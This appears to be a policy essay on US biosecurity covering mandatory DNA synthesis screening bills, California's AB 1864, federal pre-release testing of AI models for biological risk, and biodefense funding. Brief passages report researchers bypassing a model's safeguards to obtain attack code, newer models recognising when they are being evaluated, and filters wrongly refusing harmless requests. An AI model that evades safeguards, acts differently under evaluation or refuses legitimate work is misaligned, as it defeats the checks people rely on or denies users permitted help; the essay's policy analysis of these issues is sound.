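Hovde and colleagues cite an expert estimate that 20 percent of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. An attacker can look for the companies that fill those orders, so even a small gap is a risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that, in tests, several American companies shipped fragments of listed viruses to residential addresses without asking any questions.

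IFP describes a model of this problem developed with the biotechnologist Rocco Casagrande. A simulated attacker who doesn't give up or get caught before ordering picks a supplier, and can try again after a refusal. Increasing screening from 10 to 20 percent of suppliers barely changes the outcome, but the benefit grows quickly once the share passes 50 or 60 percent.

A simple calculation gives a curve of the same shape. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, makes three attempts, and never gets past a supplier that screens. All three attempts fail 0.8 percent of the time if 20 percent of suppliers screen (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), and 51 percent of the time if 80 percent do.

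IFP's target of 80 percent relies heavily on deterrence, because a 51 percent chance of stopping an attacker isn't very reassuring. IFP compares screening with LoJack, a hidden transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so auto theft fell sharply in cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars carried it. Similarly, an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen risks an investigation with every order.

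That comparison fails if the attacker can find out who screens. NSTM-6 makes this easier because grant recipients need to know which suppliers are certified, and an attacker could use the same information to look for those that aren't. Under a universal law, an attacker would have to assume that every supplier in the country screens. IFP's model uses probabilities chosen by its creators, who work for Sentinel Bio, which funds screening projects. The claim that 80 percent coverage is enough depends on those exact numbers, though the steep rise at high coverage doesn't.

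### Who supports a universal law

DNA manufacturers are among the most active supporters of such a law. Twist, IDT and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed the main Senate bill, according to the Office of Senator Tom Cotton, as has Aclid, which sells screening services and would gain customers. NTI also wants Congress to cover the whole market. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) praised the Senate bill for setting practical standards that many leading American firms already follow.

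The widest show of support is a June 4, 2026 open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, which the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, helped organize. The signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI. The heads of Twist and Ansa, the Nobel laureate David Baker, NTI's president Christine Wormuth and former White House biosecurity officials also signed. The signatories ask Congress to require screening of orders for DNA and for the machines that make it, and to require suppliers to keep records so that investigators can trace a threat that screening misses.

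The signatories call the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats "genuinely mixed" and write that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. That is probably why Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher and co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, was willing to sign alongside the heads of the largest AI companies. The AI executives were asking for a rule that would bind another industry and might relieve some of the pressure on their own. The DNA companies' support is stronger evidence than theirs that the rule is workable, because the DNA companies would have to follow it, although most of the new burden would fall on their competitors.

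### The bills in Congress

Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced S. 3741, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, on January 29, 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department one year to write binding rules for any company that makes synthetic DNA or RNA and sells it to people in the United States, wherever the company is based. The rules would also cover companies that make or resell synthesis machines.

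Each supplier would have to check orders against a list of sequences of concern that Commerce maintains, and verify that its customers are legitimate. It would also need a way to report suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy and checks for buyers who split a dangerous sequence among several companies. Commerce would audit suppliers and test them at random intervals. A supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem before losing its approved status. The attorney general could sue individuals for up to $500,000 and other violators for up to $750,000.

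The bill would also create a "governance sandbox" at NIST, a secure setting where companies and outside experts can try out biosecurity tools and forms of regulation. It would bar anyone who receives federal funds from buying from a supplier that doesn't comply. This rule is also broader than NSTM-6, which applies only to recipients of life sciences funding.

The text has some surprising omissions. It does not define "sequence of concern", which leaves the definition to Commerce, and it does not require record-keeping, although the open letter's signatories asked for it. It covers companies that resell machines but not those that resell DNA made by someone else. It also would not cover an American supplier that sells only to foreign customers.

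The House bill, H.R. 10197, from Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan, has the official purpose of improving the security of nucleic acid synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce" (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants their sponsors to merge them. The merged bill would cover every supplier, every reseller and every maker of benchtop machines, and it would apply to sales to foreign customers. The Commerce Department would write the rules within a year, and NIST would have authority to test screeners, including with AI-designed sequences.

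Neither bill has left committee. S. 3741 has been with the Senate Commerce Committee since January, and H.R. 10197 went to House Energy and Commerce after it was introduced on August 31. Both will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The open letter's signatories wanted a law this session, but by November NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress.

A narrower bill has made more progress. The House passed H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, in July 2026, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*. The bill would set up a consortium to develop best practices and authorize $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 through 2031, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money, but the bill could ease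 doubts about whether NIST can afford its work under NSTM-6.

### California's law

California acted before Congress by enacting AB 1864, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026. The law covers companies that make synthetic DNA or benchtop synthesizers in the state or sell them to customers there. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), requires these companies to follow the 2024 federal framework and post a public statement that they do. It also makes the framework's "should" recommendations for suppliers mandatory. The state attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each day of a violation.

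The California legislature adopted the September 2024 version of the framework and specified that later federal changes would not apply unless California amended its law. Five weeks after the signing, NSTM-6 replaced the framework. California will therefore enforce a standard that the federal government has dropped, including the framework's stricter second stage from October 13, 2027.

| | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 | AB 1864 |
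|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Recipients of federal life sciences money and the suppliers they buy from | Companies that make and sell DNA or RNA to US customers; makers and resellers of synthesis machines | Suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in California |
| Who writes the rules | NIST, under White House policy | Commerce, with technical standards from NIST | The legislature, which adopted the 2024 federal framework |
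| Who tests screening | NIST | NIST tests screening methods; Commerce audits suppliers | No government testing |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, False Claims Act liability | Up to $750,000, or $500,000 for an individual | Up to $5,000 a day |
| Record-keeping | Eight years | No duty in the bill | Three years, under the 2024 framework |
| Testing sandbox | NTI lists none | At NIST, within a year | None |
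| Status | Full force in October 2027 | In Senate committee | Signed into law |

Gammack credits California for acting but warns that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer and easy to avoid. The open letter's signatories had hoped to prevent a patchwork by asking states to copy existing federal guidelines. California did so, but its rules diverged from the federal ones almost immediately. As written, S. 3741 wouldn't solve the problem, because it replaces only voluntary federal guidelines and has no clause overriding state law.

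### Small firms, researchers and the large suppliers

A legal duty to screen would be hardest on companies that fill few orders. Hovde and colleagues expect screening to be cheap in the United States partly because large companies can spread fixed costs over many orders, which small companies can't do. Their main reply is that clear rules would reduce the cost for everyone. Nearly all the suppliers and scientists they interviewed said the biggest cost of screening was uncertainty about what counts as good enough. They also suggest lighter paperwork for start-ups that work closely with each customer and so already know who is buying. That is sensible for honest firms, but a careless one could claim to know its customers just as well, so the random tests in S. 3741 would have to include small suppliers.

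Researchers lose time when a supplier questions an order, and someone who buys from three companies has to pass three separate checks. S. 3741 would let suppliers offer faster review to universities and other institutions with good records, and would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. IFP proposes a single credential that every supplier would accept. This would save a lot of duplicated work, but a customer approved by mistake could then pass every supplier's check.

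Some critics suspect that large suppliers want regulation because it would keep out new competitors. Mehta and Hopkins list this risk, known as regulatory capture, among the key challenges for screening policy. Hovde and two colleagues reply that few experts consider it a serious risk in this industry. They argue that economies of scale already keep newcomers out of the bulk market, while specialized firms compete on their ability to make difficult sequences, so screening is a small part of their costs. Two of these three colleagues work for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for mandatory screening.

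They are probably right that sequence checks alone would not shut anyone out. But the risk of capture depends on rules that Commerce has yet to write. Those rules would determine how much paperwork, auditing and staffing the law requires, and the largest companies can afford to take part in every consultation. Twist and IDT, two of the four big bulk suppliers, have endorsed the bill. Their support could reflect responsible firms' frustration at being undercut, a wish for fewer rivals, or both.

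### Federal control over sequences used for vaccines

Jon Fleetwood objects to the government's power more than to the cost. In *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*, he argues that S. 3741 would give the federal government permanent authority over the genetic sequences needed to develop vaccines, whether or not anyone had declared a pandemic. He also points out that officials could quickly expand the list of controlled sequences.

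Under the bill, the supplier screens the order and the customer, as large suppliers already do. A vaccine laboratory should have no trouble explaining its work. The bill doesn't prohibit anyone from buying a listed sequence or require a federal license for each order.

The objection is partly right, though, because the bill could delay vaccine research in a new outbreak. Commerce might use the bill's fast procedure to list the pathogen's genes in the same week that vaccine developers start ordering them. The bill sets no deadline for resolving a flagged order and makes no special provision for emergencies. Faster review for trusted institutions would help, but the bill wouldn't require suppliers to offer it. Congress could fix this by adding a short clause that requires quick decisions on orders for vaccine and drug research during an outbreak.

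### Ways to a pathogen that need no DNA order

Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to buy its genome. IFP calls live pathogens a "comparably important chokepoint" and notes that modifying an existing organism is far easier than building one from scratch. The first step of the argument therefore holds for pathogens that people design or reconstruct, but much less for those they can get from nature or a laboratory. The select agent rules control listed pathogens in laboratories, and a screening law would add little to those controls.

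The objection weakens large claims about screening more than it weakens the case for a law. Closing one route is worthwhile if many attackers would have used it, and AI-designed pathogens make ordering synthetic DNA a more important route because nobody can collect them from nature. For the other routes, IFP proposes safeguards at pathogen collections, contract research firms and cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers.

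### Foreign suppliers and foreign laws

About a third of suppliers of gene-length DNA are in China, and researchers told Hovde and colleagues that American biotechnology companies increasingly send low-cost bulk orders there. Some Chinese suppliers belong to the industry's voluntary screening consortium, but as of January 2026 only one had declared that it followed the 2024 American framework. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) find that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify. They attribute this largely to governments that have never considered the issue, especially in poorer countries, rather than to active opposition.

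The main reply is that foreign companies want American customers. S. 3741 would apply to any supplier selling into the United States, so a Chinese company would have to meet American standards or give up that business. Hovde and colleagues regard either result as an improvement. There is some evidence that the incentive works. IFP spoke with a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers needed to qualify for American research grants. But this is one company in an allied country, and it was responding to existing grant rules.

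Enforcement would be harder against a foreign supplier with no American office or assets. The attorney general could sue, but might have no practical way to collect the money. A privately funded American buyer could order from that supplier without violating S. 3741, because the bill puts the duty on the seller and restricts only buyers who receive federal funds. IFP suggests import controls as one way to extend a national rule abroad, but border agents currently lack a reliable way to recognize unapproved shipments of DNA.

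Other governments are considering similar rules. IFP reports that Britain has named mandatory screening a priority in its biological security strategy. The European Union has made screening a core security provision of its Biotech Act, a package that otherwise mostly loosens regulation, and New Zealand has introduced its own legislation. None of these governments had put a mandate into effect when IFP published its guide in June 2026.

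Only about 36 percent of gene-length suppliers are based in countries that American and European mandates would cover. That is well below the 50 to 60 percent at which large benefits begin in IFP's model, although voluntary screening elsewhere would add to the total. An attacker in the United States would find it much harder to buy dangerous DNA, because the law would also cover foreign suppliers that sell to American customers. Someone in a country without such a law could still order from a local supplier that never sells to Americans, and a pandemic that began there would still reach the United States. To stop that person, China and other governments would have to require screening themselves.

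## The case for mandatory federal testing of AI models

A DNA supplier can refuse an order only after someone has decided what to order. Testing AI models before release would identify risks earlier, by measuring how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon. No federal law requires such tests. The companies that build frontier models run their own, decide whether the results are acceptable, and choose how much to publish. Supporters of a mandate want a federal body to run or supervise the tests, and some also want it to have the power to block releases.

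### Why supporters don't want to rely on the companies

Each AI company currently judges the safety of its own models. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and gave selected companies and government agencies early access so they could fix their systems. SecureBio, in *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, calls this an "ad hoc success" because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. Nothing requires other developers to do the same with a model unusually good at biology.

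Commercial pressure favors release, because a company that delays a model gives its rivals time to catch up, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on other people. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. A month later, the company announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date or the new one, which is a fair complaint about any voluntary restraint, even a sincere one.

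The government also has intelligence that AI companies lack. A developer can measure whether its model answers virology questions better than a virologist does, but it probably can't know which agents a hostile state is working on or which step caused a past weapons program to fail. Officials with access to that intelligence could build tests around these details without revealing them.

The last argument concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy without the original safety filters, as the newsletter ChinaTalk points out, and nobody can recall the copies. Officials can still assess the risk by testing a model after release, but they can prevent a dangerous model from spreading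 only if it is tested beforehand.

### What CAISI does now

CAISI began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biological weapons. CAISI cannot delay a release or require developers to give it access to a model.

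CAISI has published little on biology. In late 2024 it issued joint reports with its British counterpart on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Both models were tested on biological research tasks, but they are now long out of date. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research altogether, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally. The office is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

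Companies may privately learn from CAISI's tests, but outsiders such as legislators and hospital planners can't tell what CAISI has found about the biological abilities of current models.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. ChinaTalk calls this the "Fable ban".

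The government acted under export-control law, since it had no statute for testing or licensing AI models. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which Commerce uses to tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a license for a particular export. Bloomberg published the text on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* The letter cited two authorities, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies:

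- **50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- **15 CFR 744.22(b)**, part of the Export Administration Regulations, lets Commerce require a license when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits the letter well. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, because the user never receives the underlying technology. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress, would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

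Commerce could argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay answers this well by noting that Commerce's rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though a determined engineer can work backward from it to the source code. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

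The order concerned hacking rather than biology. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could do the same, although the company had an obvious interest in that finding. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases.

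Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restrictions on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI had reached that view of the old safeguards before June 9, officials could have weighed it against the Amazon report, and customers might not have lost access for 18 days. The episode therefore supports testing before release more than it supports export controls.

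### The policy that followed

The administration already had a policy on unreleased models when it sent the letter. On June 2 Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. An earlier draft provided for 90 days, and one early version would have made the review mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

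The order's benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, which leaves an important gap for biosecurity. A model that was exceptional at biology but ordinary at hacking would not qualify for review. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release.

The government has pressed AI companies harder than the order suggests. In June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after officials asked it to, DW reported. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold models back from British testers until it was satisfied that American systems were secure, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request affected the British institute whose joint reports with CAISI contain much of what the public knows about government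 testing.

Officials finished the detailed framework for the voluntary reviews in August but had not published it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. They later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

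Biology does appear in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pledge that six technology companies signed on September 29. Under the four layers of control that Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists, each company will:

1. monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical risks during training and use;
2. have an internal team check that the monitoring works;
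3. hire an outside auditor;
4. give a committee of its board the job of enforcing repairs.

Trump called the pledge "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism. After a meeting with the companies on December 3, the White House announced that they would hire the auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House statement. These deadlines make a broken promise easier to notice, but a company that breaks one faces only embarrassment.

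### Forms a legal duty could take

Proposals for a binding rule differ mainly in what happens when a model looks dangerous.

| Duty | What it involves | Example | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes its safety plans and reports serious incidents | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | None |
| Audit | An outside firm checks the developer's safeguards | Illinois law, Great American AI Act draft | Unclear in the federal draft |
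| Testing before release | The developer or an agency tests for dangerous capabilities | Belfer Center report, Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Under the bill, for developers that don't take part |
| Conditional release | The government can block or reverse a release that fails | Anthropic's 2026 framework | Yes |
| Licensing | The developer waits for official approval | The June 12 letter, in effect | Yes, by default |
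| Liability | The developer pays for harm afterward | AI LEAD Act | None |

Some states already require disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. New York's RAISE Act is very similar. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI finds that a company can comply without revealing much. He gives the example of xAI, whose framework describes its safety practices only in cursory terms. Neither law requires a government test, but both give the public a written commitment to hold a company to, which is more than federal law provides.

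The reliability of **audits** depends on who controls the auditor. Illinois requires audits, but the AI company chooses and pays the auditor, which gives auditors an incentive to compete by being lenient. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), would have CAISI license auditors and write conflict-of-interest rules. It would also let Commerce set minimum quality standards for the documents companies publish. Bullock calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes it as written, mainly because it would displace state laws and partly because developers might face no penalty for ignoring an auditor's advice. A separate Belfer Center proposal would use licensed private auditors to enforce biosecurity safeguards against outcomes the government defines.

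Sherwood Randall's *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, calls for mandatory biosecurity evaluations before release, monitoring for misuse afterward, and incident reporting, with CAISI or another federal body setting the standards. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would instead require developers to submit the most powerful models to a Department of Energy testing program and bar the release of any model whose developer refuses. The department's laboratories already do classified weapons work, so their tests could use classified threat information, which CAISI's unclassified evaluations cannot.

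Under **conditional release**, failing a test has consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal evaluation in 2026. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a release, while Anthropic's plan, which the company compares to aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse one (Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the mandatory tests to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

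**Licensing** goes further because the developer must wait for approval. Bullock reports that senior officials have considered a system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of new drugs, and describes the Fable order as a licensing regime in all but name. If an understaffed agency fails to act, licensing delays every model, while conditional release lets dangerous models through. Either failure is plausible given CAISI's present condition.

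Liability is an alternative to reviewing models in advance. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under product liability rules. Lawsuits suit frequent, limited harms better than a pandemic, where the damage could exceed everything a company owns and investigators might never prove which model the attacker used. Sherwood Randall instead proposes rewarding developers that pass independent audits and test their models rigorously with some legal protection.

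Requiring tests, and letting the government block models that fail on defined biological grounds, seems the best way to address a risk of rare but irreversible harm. Disclosure alone relies on the company's judgment, and liability applies only after the harm has occurred. Full licensing would delay every frontier release to catch the few that pose a serious biological risk.

### Deciding which models a law covers

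Most existing laws apply to models based on the computing used to train them. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A computing threshold is convenient because developers can estimate the figure before training and auditors can check it against records. Legislators chose it because they assumed the most capable models would use the most computing.

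Anthropic has now published evidence against that assumption. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discloses that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that this figure includes the later stages of training, so a law could not solve the problem by counting those stages too. The largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more. Even so, a threshold that misses most of a leading company's new models can't serve as the only criterion.

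Anthropic's Sam McCandlish draws the same conclusion in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish adds that the rules did not cover the Hugging Face incident, a July 2026 intrusion by AI agents, because they relied on a threshold of 10^26 operations. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

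The lower threshold would also go out of date. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in just over two years. An equally dangerous model would then fall below the threshold.

Other measures of training have similar problems. OpenAI has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training (lower is better). In Kaplan's comparison, reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower score on a general capability index (137 against 149). A limit on loss would have restricted the weaker model first, because o3 gained much of its ability in later training.

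A law could select models for testing by their capabilities, but officials would have to test each model to learn whether the law covered it. Testing in two stages would probably solve this problem. Models above a low computing threshold would be given a short, inexpensive set of biology questions, and those that did well would go on to full evaluation. Sherwood Randall's proposal is a step toward this approach because it combines computing and biological thresholds. Congress would also have to let an agency update both kinds of threshold without new legislation, or the law would soon have the same problem as SB 53.

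### Biological AI models

Rules written for frontier companies would miss most biological AI models. Evo 2, a genome model that the nonprofit Arc Institute and its partners released in 2025, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, roughly a fiftieth of SB 53's threshold. Its developers published the weights. The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110 would have covered it, but Trump revoked that order a month before Evo 2 appeared. Revenue thresholds would also miss models built by university laboratories, which earn nothing from them.

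Biological models also need different tests from chatbots, because testing whether a model can coach a beginner reveals little about a tool that beginners can't use. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) also finds that the differences between the two kinds of model complicate any single approach to both. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends facilities for testing frontier, open-weight and specialized biological models before release, but building them would not by itself require academic developers to use them.

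Under managed access, the developer keeps the model on its own servers and admits users who verify their identity and the purpose of their work. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos 5 in cybersecurity. Scientists then can't inspect the model, adapt it to their own data or easily reproduce one another's results. These restrictions seem justified for a tool that could help redesign human viruses, but much harder to justify for one that predicts how plant proteins fold.

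Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants, so the model performs poorly on those viruses. This also makes it less useful to researchers working on vaccines against them. The protection is limited once the weights are public, because someone with the skill and the missing data could train the model further.

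That limit is the main reason to control the data. Sherwood Randall proposes a federal office for biological data, stricter access rules for more sensitive datasets, and a requirement that AI developers disclose more about the biological data they train on. Controls would do little for genome sequences that have been in public databases for decades. They could still work for new measurements of how particular changes affect a pathogen, which are expensive to produce and mostly come from government-funded laboratories. The Pacific Forum argues that the danger comes from combining freely available model designs with freely available data, so restricting either one makes the combination harder.

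Federal grant conditions suit biological models better than frontier models because many developers of biological models depend on federal research money. The July 2026 policy on high-risk research could have applied such conditions but exempts work done only on computers. An agency could require a short review before a grant-funded team publishes the weights of a model trained on data from human pathogens. Few projects would need this review, and Congress would not have to act.

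### Objections and replies

Critics of mandatory testing worry that it would hinder research. Safeguards that satisfy an examiner tend to block legitimate work too. Anthropic acknowledges that the filter it built to end the June dispute flags more harmless requests during routine coding. A ChinaTalk article complains that safeguards rerouted ordinary questions about DNA screening to a weaker model. A government test would give companies a strong reason to block more. Examiners could reduce this pressure by measuring wrongful refusals as well as dangerous answers, and by giving companies credit for providing verified access to biologists. They would still have to decide how much hindrance to research to accept for a given gain in safety, and no proposal includes a formula for that.

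Foreign open-weight models are a harder problem because a US testing requirement can't stop a Chinese company from publishing weights. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese frontier models match leading Western ones on benchmarks of biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, but have significantly weaker safeguards, and many are open-weight. Blocking a US model would therefore achieve little if an attacker could download an equally capable Chinese one.

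The objection is strongest against rules for abilities that are already widespread. It is weaker when an American company is the first to reach a new ability, because a delay gives vaccine makers and DNA suppliers time to prepare, much as Mythos's early users had time to repair their software. Government testers could also examine foreign models after release. This would show officials which abilities they must assume an attacker has, though it would not remove the danger. ChinaTalk itself recommends putting DNA screening on the agenda for US–China talks on AI, since screening protects against a dangerous design no matter which model produced it.

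Tests can also mislead, because a model that passes may fail under a more skilled examiner. Kaplan also warns that newer models are better at recognizing when they are being evaluated. An official pass might give false reassurance or help a company defend itself in court. Mandatory testing should at least be combined with the post-release monitoring that Sherwood Randall recommends, and no law should treat a pass as proof of safety.

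Some critics worry less about the testing itself than about the government's control over it. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told The Register that a government role in choosing who gets early access could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware reports. The worry is realistic, since the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in 2026, and Anthropic was suing over the label. Secrecy also gives large companies an advantage. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview of the August framework.

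Those are serious objections to discretion, but officials already have broad discretion under the voluntary system. In June they shut down a product with a confidential letter. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* suggests that developers may feel unable to refuse a "voluntary" review by the same government. A statute could limit that discretion by defining the dangerous capabilities, setting a deadline for each review and letting companies appeal to a court. The details of biological tests would have to remain secret, but the government could publish the procedure and the reasons for its decisions. A law that created the testing power without those limits would make Londoño's concern worse.

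## The case for more biodefense money and a rebuilt White House staff

Screening and model testing aim to stop an attack before anyone releases a pathogen. Supporters of a larger biodefense budget expect some attackers to get past those barriers. They want the country to be able to spot an outbreak early, trace its source and keep people alive. Most of this work would also help in a natural epidemic or after a laboratory accident, so its value doesn't depend on how much AI helps attackers.

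The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense argued in July 2026 that even well-hardened safeguards on commercial AI models are not enough. Those safeguards don't apply to open models, and AI-designed sequences can get past traditional screening. The Commission concluded that "no single intervention can close" these gaps. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* also calls for several layers of defense, and Gronvall likewise treats DNA screening as one tool among many.

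How well the barriers work also depends on who is attacking. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes a RAND report which found that limits on materials and information might stop a person with few resources but might not hinder a government with its own laboratories. To dissuade a government, RAND's researchers propose increasing the expected downsides of an attack and reducing its expected benefits.

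### Deterrence by resilience

Sherwood Randall bases a strategy on that idea. Deterrence usually means making an attack too hard to carry out or threatening to punish the attacker. Both work less well when the necessary skills are spreading and the source of an outbreak is hard to identify. "Deterrence by resilience" is meant instead to reduce an adversary's confidence that an attack will succeed, spread widely or bring a strategic advantage. A state that expects the United States to detect a new disease within days and contain it has less reason to release one.

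This reasoning applies better to a government seeking a military advantage than to a person who only wants to kill people, and it doesn't apply to a virus that jumps from cattle to farm workers. Since nobody can explain why biological attacks have been so rare, it is also hard to say which attackers would change their minds. The case for limiting the damage is stronger because it holds for all of these threats.

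Sherwood Randall wants Congress to set legal standards for how much of the country a monitoring system must cover and how fast it must detect a threat. The system would test wastewater and use metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and so can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. A Biological Early Warning Trust Fund would protect the system from the usual loss of interest between outbreaks by paying for it several years at a time, releasing extra money automatically in an emergency and matching what states spend.

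Attribution means working out whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate, and who caused it. Without it, a threat of punishment is not credible. According to Homeland Security News Wire's summary, the Commission's report *Seeking the Source* finds that attribution has improved since the anthrax letters of 2001 but that the country is still not fully ready to identify the next attacker. Sherwood Randall proposes turning FELIX, an intelligence research program that looks for signs of genetic engineering, into a permanent operation with a reference library of the engineering signatures of laboratories known to work with dangerous pathogens. The library would be less useful against a first-time attacker or a design produced mostly by an AI model. The Commission therefore wants watermarks in biological design software, although someone with a copy of an open model could probably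 remove them.

To speed up the response, Sherwood Randall proposes a reserve of private laboratories, computing power and factories that the government could call on in an emergency. The reserve would be modeled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which airlines commit planes to the military. Large hospitals would keep contracts and staff ready for clinical trials, so doctors could test new drugs during an outbreak.

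### Products with one customer

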